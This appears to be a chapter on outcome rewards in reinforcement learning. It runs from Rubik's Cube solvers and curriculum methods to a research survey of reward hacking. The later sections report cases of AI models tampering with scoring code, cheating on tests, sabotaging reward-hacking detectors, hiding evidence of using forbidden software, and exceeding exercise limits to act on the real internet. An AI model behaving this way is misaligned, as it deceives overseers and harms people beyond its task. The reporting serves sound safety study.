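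This score is a sensible measure of progress for someone following the method, but it doesn't track how many turns the cube is from solved. A cube one quarter-turn from solved scores 4 if the turned face is the top, because the lower two layers and the top cross are intact. If it is any of the other five faces, the turn has broken the bottom cross and the cube scores 0, the same as a thoroughly scrambled one. A cube with three top corners in the wrong positions scores 5, although it is at least eight turns from solved. During the eight-turn solution, the score drops from 5 to 0 on the first turn and stays there until the last turn takes it to 7.

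Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5 a cube that was three turns from solved, along with the stage score. The model's first program looked for single turns or pairs of turns that raised the score, and made a few random turns whenever it found none. After 1,210 turns, the net gain was zero, as it had been in all but one of the program's 30 progress reports. Several more searches for a higher score also failed. The model then stopped using the score and built the bottom cross directly. By then the cube was well scrambled, and the model was following the beginner's method.

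CubeBench calculates its reward as the change in the score from one turn to the next. Without discounting, this is the potential form, so the shortest solution would remain the best policy for an agent that is also penalized for each turn. In practice, an agent that relies on the score to guide its search is rewarded only for reaching states where the method's stages are complete. A short solution may not pass through any of these states until its last few turns, so the agent is much more likely to learn the method, including its extra turns.

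To write the score, the designer has to know the stages and their order. The score doesn't change within a stage, so to make it useful there, they would also have to reward the steps of each sequence, including those that break finished parts. Someone who knows all that could program the method directly. Korf's program worked this way. Once its table of sequences was full, it solved cubes by looking up each sequence, without any search.

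## How can a program learn when only the finished state is scored?

A program can learn to solve the cube without a list of stages if it begins by practicing on cubes that are nearly solved. Earlier learned solvers were reliable only for cubes within about five turns of solved. In 2018, a program called DeepCube learned to solve thoroughly scrambled cubes with a reward that depends only on whether the cube is solved.

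### Practising backwards from the solved cube

In *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, McAleer, Agostinelli and colleagues (2018) trained a program called DeepCube with a reward of 1 for a turn that solves the cube and −1 for every other turn. An untrained agent would almost never solve a scrambled cube, so DeepCube generates practice cubes by randomly turning the faces of a solved one. Some of these are only a turn or two from solved.

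Its successor, DeepCubeA, is easier to follow because it counts costs. Agostinelli, McAleer and Shmakov described it in 2019 in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*. Each turn costs 1 and the solved cube has a cost of 0. If $J(s)$ is the program's current estimate of the cost-to-go from state $s$, training replaces it with

$$J'(s) = \min_a \left(1 + J(s_a)\right)$$

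where $s_a$ is the state that turn $a$ leads to. The program tries all 12 turns in a simulator, takes the lowest estimate among the resulting states and adds one.

Suppose that every estimate starts at 0 and that the program updates all the states at once, again and again:

| Distance from solved | Start | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
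| One turn | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two turns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Three turns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A cube one turn from solved has the solved cube as a neighbour, so its estimate becomes 1 + 0 = 1 and stays there. A cube two turns from solved also gets an estimate of 1 at first, but the second update raises it to 2 because all its neighbours then have an estimate of 1. The third update raises the estimate for cubes three turns from solved to 3, because their neighbours all have an estimate of 2. After 26 updates every estimate is right, because no cube is more than 26 turns from solved.

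Correct estimates spread outwards from the solved cube. Cubes they haven't yet reached all have the same estimate, which rises by 1 with each update, so the program can't use it to tell which turn is better. A program that practised only on thoroughly scrambled cubes would learn almost entirely from these estimates. Agostinelli and colleagues scrambled each practice cube with between 1 and 30 turns, with each number of turns equally likely, so at least one cube in 30 was a single turn from solved.

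No computer can store a table with $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so DeepCubeA uses a neural network to estimate how many moves each cube is from being solved. The network trained on 10 billion cubes in 36 hours, at most one in four billion of all possible cubes, so it has to generalise to the rest.

Training a network on its own estimates can go wrong. DeepCube's training sometimes diverged or settled on a useless solution until McAleer and colleagues gave more weight to practice cubes close to solved. DeepCubeA calculates its targets with a frozen copy of the network and updates the copy only when the training error falls below a threshold.

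The network learns a measure of progress that counting pieces doesn't provide. An expert's exact answers wouldn't have helped much. Agostinelli and colleagues trained an identical network to copy the true distances from a hand-made solver. That network predicted distances more accurately for cubes scrambled 20 or more times, but it was worse at solving cubes with shorter scrambles when it followed only its own estimates.

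### Searching with the estimates

Because the estimates contain errors, both programs search ahead instead of simply making the turn that leads to the lowest one.

DeepCube uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends the most promising sequences of turns. McAleer and colleagues tested it on 640 cubes, each scrambled with 1,000 random turns. It solved each one within the one-hour limit, taking a median of 10 minutes and 30 turns. Kociemba's two-phase solver took less than a second per cube, but DeepCube's solution was at least as short in 55% of cases.

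DeepCubeA uses a version of A*, a standard method for finding routes. It keeps a list of the states it has reached and continues from those with the lowest value of

$$f(x) = \lambda\, g(x) + h(x)$$

where $g(x)$ is the number of turns made so far and $h(x)$ is the network's estimate of the number remaining. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.6. A state reached in 5 turns with an estimated 12 to go scores 15, and a state reached in 10 turns with an estimated 10 to go scores 16, so the search continues from the first. With $\lambda = 0$ it would ignore the turns already made and prefer the second. A lower $\lambda$ generally finds a solution sooner, but the solution tends to be longer.

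DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 of its test cubes. It found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them, a solution two turns too long for 36.4%, and one four turns too long for 3.3%. Its solutions averaged 21.5 turns and took an average of 24 seconds to find on four graphics processors. A hand-made solver that always finds a shortest solution took 2.2 seconds, but it relies on sophisticated group theory and needs 182 gigabytes of tables, while DeepCubeA's network takes up 0.06 gigabytes.

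Both programs also learned a technique that people use on the cube, although nobody had put it into the reward or the training data. They often turned one face, turned another and then turned the first one back, as in the first three turns of the eight-turn solution for three misplaced corners. This pattern made up 13.1% of three-turn sequences in DeepCubeA's solutions, compared with 9.2% in the hand-made solver's.

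### Predicting the length of the scramble

Later solvers found shorter solutions with an even simpler training target. CayleyPy, the program in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes* (Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues, 2025), also scrambles a solved cube, but it trains its network to predict the number of random turns in the scramble. This training needs no reward and no comparison of neighbouring states.

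The number of scrambling turns can differ from the distance. For example, turning the same face four times in the same direction returns the cube to where it started, so a four-turn scramble can end at distance zero. The network in effect learns the average number of random turns that lead to a given state. Douglas and Fraser-Taliente (2025) point out in *Diffusion Models for Cayley Graphs* that this average is just as useful for choosing turns, as long as it rises with the true distance.

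CayleyPy then uses beam search. At each step it considers every turn from the states it is holding and keeps only the most promising results, up to a set number called the beam width. On DeepCubeA's 1,000 test cubes, one network found a shortest solution for 75.4% with a beam width of about 262,000, and a network of the same design reached 97.3% with a width of about 17 million. Taking the best solution from 26 separately trained networks raised this to 98.4%.

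Much of the improvement therefore came from searching more widely. Training on more than about 8 billion examples made little further difference. The method also works on larger cubes, for which nobody has a practical way of finding shortest solutions. On 43 scrambled 4×4×4 cubes from a public competition with over 1,000 teams, Chervov and colleagues averaged 46.5 turns. Taking the best competition entry for each cube gives an average of 53.5.

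A better-trained policy can replace some of the search. Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks*, train two policies together. One scrambles a solved cube and the other unscrambles it. Training pushes the two policies to assign matching probabilities to each path, and adds a penalty that favours short paths. The researchers proved that if the average path is as short as possible, the unscrambling policy uses only shortest solutions. Training only approximates this, so they also use beam search.

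These are the shares of 3×3×3 test cubes that each method solved within 100 turns:

| Beam width | Generative flow network | CayleyPy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 0% |
| 8 | 98.4% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 100% | 68.7% |
| 512 | 100% | 100% |

Even with a beam width of 1, which involves no real search, the new policy solved nearly half of the cubes. The advantage disappears with wide beams. At a width of about 262,000, the new method averaged 21.20 turns and CayleyPy averaged 21.15. The new method was still faster, taking 1.7 seconds per cube instead of 6.2, because its network rates all 12 turns at once, while CayleyPy's evaluates each resulting state separately.

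### What the designers still had to supply

None of these solvers needed anyone to define progress. According to Agostinelli and colleagues, they needed a way of describing states to the network, an exact model of what each move does, the goal state, and a model of the moves in reverse. The reverse model is easy for the cube because turning the same face the other way undoes any turn.

Reversing moves is harder in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box that ends up in a corner is stuck. If a program started from the finished puzzle and pushed boxes at random, it would create many positions that have no solution and miss many that do. The researchers therefore had the program generate practice positions by pulling boxes instead. DeepCubeA then solved all 1,000 test puzzles. The researchers had to understand how Sokoban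 works to come up with the pulling move, but they didn't have to be good at the game.

Designers also need to take care when creating practice states for the cube. Douglas and Fraser-Taliente explain that turning the faces can reach only one in 12 of the possible arrangements, so if a designer took the pieces out and put them back at random, 11 out of 12 cubes would be unsolvable. Pulling out a single corner and twisting it is enough to make a solvable cube unsolvable. Scrambling a solved cube with ordinary turns avoids the problem.

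The designer also has to decide how long the scrambles should be. If the longest scrambles are too short, the network gets no practice with the hardest states. Agostinelli and colleagues used up to 30 turns for the cube, 500 moves for a sliding puzzle with 15 tiles and 1,000 for Sokoban. The choice for the cube is easy for anyone who knows that it can always be solved in 26 turns or fewer.

The method therefore requires task expertise to produce the training states rather than to design the reward. This is usually better, because the rules of a puzzle are easier to write down than a measure of progress, and a mistake in them is easier to notice. But it limits the method to tasks with reliable rules. A surgeon or a negotiator can often recognise a good outcome, but nobody can produce realistic practice cases by running an operation or a negotiation backwards.

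### What OpenAI's robot hand learned

In 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) states that Kociemba's solver chose the turns. The system used reinforcement learning only to learn how to carry them out, by turning the top face 90 degrees or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

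The handling had a hand-written dense reward with three parts:

- the reduction in distance to the current target position since the previous step
- 5 for reaching the target
- −20 for dropping the cube

The first part of the reward is potential-based, apart from discounting, so moving the cube back and forth earns nothing. There is a sensible way to measure distance because each target is only one turn or flip away. The solver had already handled the part of the task where progress is hard to measure.

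The policy trained entirely on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, while a program kept widening the range of physical conditions such as friction. Akkaya and colleagues then tested it on the real hand with a sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips. The hand scrambled a solved cube, which is as difficult for it as solving a scrambled one and easier to set up. With sensors inside the cube measuring the angles of its faces, the best policy completed at least half of the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. With cameras alone, it reached the halfway point twice and never finished.

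*FINGR* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in the same way but learns to handle the cube without a reward. A person controlled the robot's fingers with a motion-capture glove, and the policy learned by imitating 435 successful turns. The system completed 297 of 300 test turns and solved all ten scrambled cubes, taking about 137 seconds for each.

These results are better than OpenAI's, but the task was easier. FINGR used a 2×2×2 cube with printed markers, and its solutions needed 12 to 26 quarter-turns. It could also put the cube down on a table and pick it up with a different grip. Four of the 185 turns in the ten solutions failed, and the system recovered each time by checking the cube and planning again. Someone who could make a turn with their own fingers could provide the demonstrations, without having to say which finger movements count as progress.

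### Treating a failure as a success at something else

Many tasks can't be run backwards, but a failed attempt at one goal often reaches a state that could have been a goal itself. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a method of the same name that learns from such attempts. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it.

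The simplest example in "Hindsight Experience Replay" is a row of $n$ bits. The agent flips one bit per step to try to match a target pattern, and the reward is −1 at every step until it does. Suppose there are four bits, the agent starts at 0000, and the target is 1011. The agent flips the second bit and then the third, and the episode ends at 0110. Every reward was −1, so the agent has learned nothing about how to reach 1011.

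The method stores this episode twice, once with the original target and once as though the target had been 0110. In the second version, the last flip reaches the target. The policy receives the target as an input along with the current bits, so over many episodes it can learn to flip any bit that differs from the target. This rule also works for targets the agent has never reached.

A standard algorithm, DQN, learned the task only for rows of up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 patterns. With the relabelled episodes, it easily learned rows of 50 bits, which have about $10^{15}$ patterns. Encouraging the agent to visit unfamiliar patterns would not have worked for these longer rows, because there are far too many to visit.

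The method has three requirements:

- There must be many possible goals, along with a test that tells whether a given state meets a given goal.
- For any state the agent reaches, the program must be able to name a goal that this state meets.
- The algorithm has to be able to learn from actions that the agent took while pursuing a different goal.

Pushing a box to a spot on a table meets the first two requirements, because any place the box ends up could have been the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was within a small distance of its target. The trained policies also worked on a real arm. To help the arm learn to lift, the researchers at first started half of the training episodes from one recorded state in which it was already holding the box.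 They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

In these experiments the method worked better with the sparse reward than with shaped ones. The researchers take this as a sign that shaping is difficult in practice, and argue that shaped rewards often compromise on the measure the designer cares about. Shaping would also have worked for the row of bits, because the number of wrong bits is a perfect measure of progress, but few tasks have such a good measure.

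Relabelling too many episodes can hurt performance. In *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, Vazaios and colleagues (2025) added the method to a search program in the style of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. The ratio of relabelled to original episodes affected performance more than anything else they varied. With too few relabelled episodes the agent struggled to learn, and with too many it lost touch with its earlier experience and became less stable.

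Relabelling failed attempts on the Rubik's Cube produces much the same examples as scrambling a solved cube and reversing the turns. A turn moves the pieces in the same way whatever colours they have, so any sequence of turns that leads from one state to another would also lead from some scrambled cube to the solved one. Ten turns that fail to solve one cube are therefore a correct solution to a different cube.

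Lin and Liang (2024), in *Solving Rubik's Cube Without Tricky Sampling*, used a related idea to train an agent on a 2×2×2 cube without starting from the solved state. Their program first makes random turns from scrambled cubes, and a network learns to predict how many turns separate any two states in the record. The program then uses the network to estimate the distance $C$ between the current state and the solved one, and gives the agent a reward of $-\log_{1.2} C$, or 100 for solving the cube. An estimated distance of eight turns gives a reward of about −11.4, and four turns gives about −7.6.

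The resulting policy solved over 99.4% of 50,000 scrambled cubes without search. The program learned its measure of progress from random turns, which gave it a dense reward that nobody had to write. But the 2×2×2 cube has fewer than four million states, and Lin and Liang expect the full cube to need a much larger network.

Contrastive reinforcement learning also measures progress using the agent's own records. It trains a network to distinguish states that followed a given action from states picked at random from other episodes. The network's output indicates how likely an action is to lead to a particular state later, and the agent chooses actions that seem likely to lead to the goal. In *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave such an agent one difficult goal, specified by a single observation of the finished state. A simulated robot arm learned to move its gripper,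 then to push a block and finally to pick it up, all before it first placed the block at the goal. The method is useful when the designer has an example of the finished state but no easier goals for the agent to practise on. Little theory explains why the agent explores so well, so it is hard to predict which other tasks the method will suit.

### Starting close to the goal

If a simulator can place the agent in any state, the agent can practise the end of the task first. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces this idea to work by Asada and colleagues on "learning from easy missions", in which the agent starts near the goal at first and then gradually farther away.

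In the 21-square corridor where every step to the left sends the agent back to the start, an agent moving at random from square 1 needs about two million moves to reach the goal. An agent placed on square 20 reaches the goal on its first step half the time. Once it has learned to step right from there, it can practise from square 19, where it again has only one new step to learn. If each attempt ends when the agent steps the wrong way, it needs two attempts per square on average, or about 40 for the whole corridor.

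The designer of a corridor can list the starting squares in order, but few tasks are that simple. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, let the program find its own starting states:

1. Place the agent in a known goal state and take a few random actions. The states it passes through become the first starting states.
2. Train the policy from these states for a while, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.
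3. Keep the states from which the agent succeeds sometimes but not always, and drop those that are now too easy or still too hard.
4. Take random actions from the states that remain to find new ones nearby, and repeat.

Because the reward is 1 or 0, the average return from a starting state is the agent's success rate from that state. To select starting states for practice, the designer only has to choose a minimum and maximum success rate.

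In one example, a robot arm has to slide a ring onto a peg. If the reward is based on the distance between the ring and the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to put the ring down beside the peg and never learns to lift it over the top first. In the reverse curriculum, the ring starts at the bottom of the peg, and random movements shift it a little way up. The arm learns to push it back down, and over time the starting positions move up the peg and off the top.

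The method assumes that the program can put the agent in any state, that the designer can supply at least one goal state, and that random actions can lead from the goal to all the relevant starting states and back. Florensa and colleagues argue that many assembly tasks satisfy these conditions, at least in simulation. Cooking an egg doesn't satisfy the third condition, because random actions can't make a cooked egg raw again. A physical robot also can't put itself in an arbitrary state unless it already has the skill to get there.

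The second assumption is stronger than being able to recognise success. For the cube they are equivalent, because anyone who can recognise a solved cube knows exactly what one looks like. In mathematics they differ, because a computer could check a proof that nobody yet knows how to write.

### Language models and groups of failed answers

Language models that learn to reason often train on questions whose answers can be checked. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, so a single reward may apply to thousands of actions.

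A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt $i$ earns a reward of $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

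Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes the difference between them 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but programs usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are therefore 0 and the reward has no effect on the model, even if one attempt was a single slip away from the right answer and another was nonsense.

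The model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that are all right or all wrong, so it learns only from questions it sometimes gets right. If it answers a question correctly 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups. That falls to 43% of groups at a 10% success rate and 0.4% at 50%. Florensa and colleagues select starting states by success rate for much the same reason.

One remedy is to skip questions that provide no signal. DAPO, a training system that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, discards every question on which the model's attempts are all right or all wrong, and draws new ones until it has a full batch. Adding this step to a version that already had the other improvements raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. This makes better use of each update, but the model still learns nothing from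 questions it never answers correctly.

Another remedy is to make more attempts. For a question with a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one right answer is about 8% with eight attempts, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. However, if the success rate is one in a million, even 256 attempts will almost always produce no right answer.

For questions that hard, researchers can use the reverse curriculum. In 2024, Xi and colleagues gave a model most of a correct worked solution and had it write only the end, then moved the starting point back towards the beginning as training went on. On eight reasoning tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 4.1 points higher on average than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward still depended only on the final answer, but somebody had to provide a worked solution to every question. If a person or a program can judge the individual steps,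 scoring them would also help to tell eight wrong answers apart.

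## What goes wrong when only the result is scored?

Rewarding only the result avoids the faulty rewards that led a boat to keep circling a lagoon and a robot arm to flip its brick. But it also gives the same score to every way of reaching the scored result, including ways the designer would never accept.

Scoring only the result does no harm on a simulated Rubik's Cube. The simulator allows only quarter-turns, so any sequence that ends in the solved state is a genuine solution, and the worst an agent can do is take more turns than necessary.

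Someone can also take a real cube apart and put the pieces back in the right places, rearrange the stickers, or swap the cube for a solved one. If a robot earns a reward of 1 whenever a camera shows six single-coloured faces, each of these earns as much as solving the cube.

Let $h$ be everything that happens in an episode and $o(h)$ the part that the check examines, such as the camera's last picture. Without discounting, the return is

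$$G(h) = c(o(h))$$

where $c$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Two episodes with the same $o(h)$ have the same return, whatever else happened in them. With discounting, the faster one has the higher return, and shortcuts are often faster.

Training then favours whichever method succeeds more often. Suppose a robot trying to solve the cube succeeds 10% of the time when it turns the faces and 90% of the time when it takes the cube apart. At first it takes the cube apart in only 5% of attempts, but these account for 32% of its successes. As a crude model of training, suppose that after each round the robot uses each method in proportion to its share of the latest successes. It then takes the cube apart 32% of the time after one round, 81% after two and 97% after three.

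*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions an early case from electronics. Researchers were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One circuit picked up radio signals from the oscillators in nearby computers instead of generating its own, so it would presumably have stopped working away from those computers.

### When is a reward hackable?

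Skalse and colleagues also gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the agent trains on. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

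In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. A robot that switches from cleaning those two rooms to cleaning only the attic gains proxy reward but does less of what the owner wants.

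If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, and the robot always cleans the same rooms, no switch raises the score while lowering the true value. If the robot can also choose at random, the proxy is hackable. Switching from cleaning the kitchen every day to cleaning the attic on a random half of days raises the score from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true value from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that once every policy with random choices is allowed, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

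A valid reward can be hackable, because validity concerns only the best policy. A proxy that gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0.1 for each of the two other rooms is valid, since the best policy cleans all three. But cleaning only the attic scores 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0.2, so the proxy favors the attic even though that leaves more rooms dirty. The owner can rely on this proxy only if training reaches the best policy.

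This definition is very strict because it covers any harmful switch that exists, however unlikely training is to make it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this definition is less strict. It is also closer to what a designer would worry about, since it depends on whether training made things worse.

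### More capable agents and flawed rewards

An agent that never discovers a shortcut can't learn to use it, so a reward that works for a weak agent may fail for a stronger one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic test of this. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxies for the true reward in four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, varying the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward.

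Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

In one of these cases, the agent controls cars that are joining a motorway. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, everyone slows to 25 metres per second. If it stays on the slip road, the other nine continue at 30, and the average is $9 \times 30 / 10 = 27$. Agents with small networks learned to merge, but agents with larger ones learned to stop the waiting car on the slip road, so its passengers never arrived.

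Checking for a positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have exposed most of these flaws. Pan and colleagues found one in three of the four cases they examined, even in agents that had finished training. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

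Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Greater ability also helped in some cases. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalised it for shooting. Larger networks steered better and scored more points, which were the true reward. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

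### Language models that write code to pass tests

Programmers check code with unit tests, which run part of a program on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected answer. Passing these tests is a natural outcome reward for a language model that writes code. A model that can edit files and run programs is also in an open setting, because it may be able to access the tests.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found many cases of this in OpenAI's 2025 model o3. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes exploits that include changing the scoring code and finding the stored answers. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and the program it wrote returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out instead of computing it.

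The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the tasks. METR found it in 0.7% of runs on a large set of software tasks and in at least 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, o3 eventually did it in every run. The difference may be because the model could read the entire scoring function in the research tasks, although those tasks may also have been harder.

These runs were evaluations, so o3 earned no reward from its scores. METR takes the behaviour as evidence of what earlier training had rewarded. Misunderstanding the task does not explain the behaviour well. After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan was what the user intended, and o3 answered no every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. When the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences,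 o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though it may have recognised the story as invented.

Counting such cases is difficult because someone has to decide what was cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description. For example, a function that should return 2 for some input might face a test that expects 3. The model was instructed to follow the description, so it could pass the tests only by cheating.

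In large codebases, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected answer was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the trend that Pan and colleagues found is not inevitable.

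Three comparisons for GPT-5, all on tasks with contradictory tests, show how much the instructions mattered:

| Change | Type of task | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Large codebases | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and call for a human | Large codebases | 54% | 9% |

The strictest instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. They may have worked better than METR's plain requests not to cheat because they gave the model an option besides passing or failing. But o3 still cheated 33% of the time on the short problems under these instructions, and the option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on OpenAI's models.

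Letting models see which tests had failed and try again raised the average pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

These percentages measure what a model does when it can't pass honestly. An agent early in training is in the same position when a task is still too hard for it. The percentages do not apply to everyday programming, where an honest solution usually exists.

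In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tests during this kind of training also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. The researchers had given the model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real training tasks where they worked. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model kept cheating.

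### Rates in 2026

Developers now publish some of these measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for two sets of impossible tasks, one that involves writing code and one that involves operating a computer through its screen.

| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to hack | Computer use | Computer use, told not to hack |
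|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview had the lowest rates of cheating on coding tasks of any Claude model up to that point, but it still cheated on one in five impossible coding tasks after being told not to. The instruction seems to have made Opus 4.6 worse at computer use, though the difference may be due to chance.

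By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described a model less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or to report unfinished tasks as complete. Internal monitoring detected it working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses, always to finish the user's task. This figure isn't comparable to the 20%, because it covers ordinary work and a different kind of misbehaviour.

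A low rate in a test is also weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. It also warns that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An outcome reward can reinforce a bad method even when the scoring has no loophole. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer, 1/4, is correct, so the reward is 1, and training makes every step of the working more likely. But the same method fails on almost every other fraction.

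Guessing has the same effect. Suppose a model can work out the answer to 20% of a set of multiple-choice questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It gets $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$ of them right, so half of its correct answers are guesses. If it writes reasoning before each guess, half of the rewarded reasoning is worthless.

Outcome rewards can still help teach a model to reason. Over many questions, sound working leads to the right answer more often than crossing out digits does, so training favours it on average. The problem is worst when a faulty method works on most of the training questions, or when only a few answers are possible. Asking for a number instead of a choice among four options makes lucky guesses much rarer. Process rewards address the problem more directly by scoring the working.

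People often care about the method even when the result is correct. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a case from a 2026 report by METR, in which an OpenAI model was supposed to use particular software. It used something else and added code to erase the evidence. Checking only the final answer would have missed both the substitution and the attempt to hide it.

### Side effects

An agent can also complete its task in a way that causes harm. An outcome reward that only checks whether a robot delivered a cup gives the same score whether or not the robot knocked over a vase on the way.

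Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that explains why this can get worse with more optimisation. If the reward covers only some of the things people care about, an agent may be able to gain a little more of those by giving up some of the rest. Under certain assumptions about these trade-offs, optimising such a reward can push the true reward down without limit.

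Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an example from a real system. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data (the flag) from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, which a check for the flag alone would not detect.

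In another assessment of incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic found that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise they had been given. The trouble came from how Mythos 5 pursued that goal. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When the researchers edited the record to make this evidence plainer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still went ahead.

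Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. One model submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and others got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. The company says these cases had minimal impact.

None of these reports establishes that an outcome reward in training caused the behaviour. They show that a capable model can do harm while working on exactly the task it was given, and that a score for completing the task would not reflect that harm.

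### Would better checkers solve the problem?

When the product contains everything that matters, improving the check is largely enough, and the reward doesn't need to change. In a formal mathematical proof, for example, a computer checks every line, so the working is part of the result, and it doesn't matter how the model came up with the lines. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

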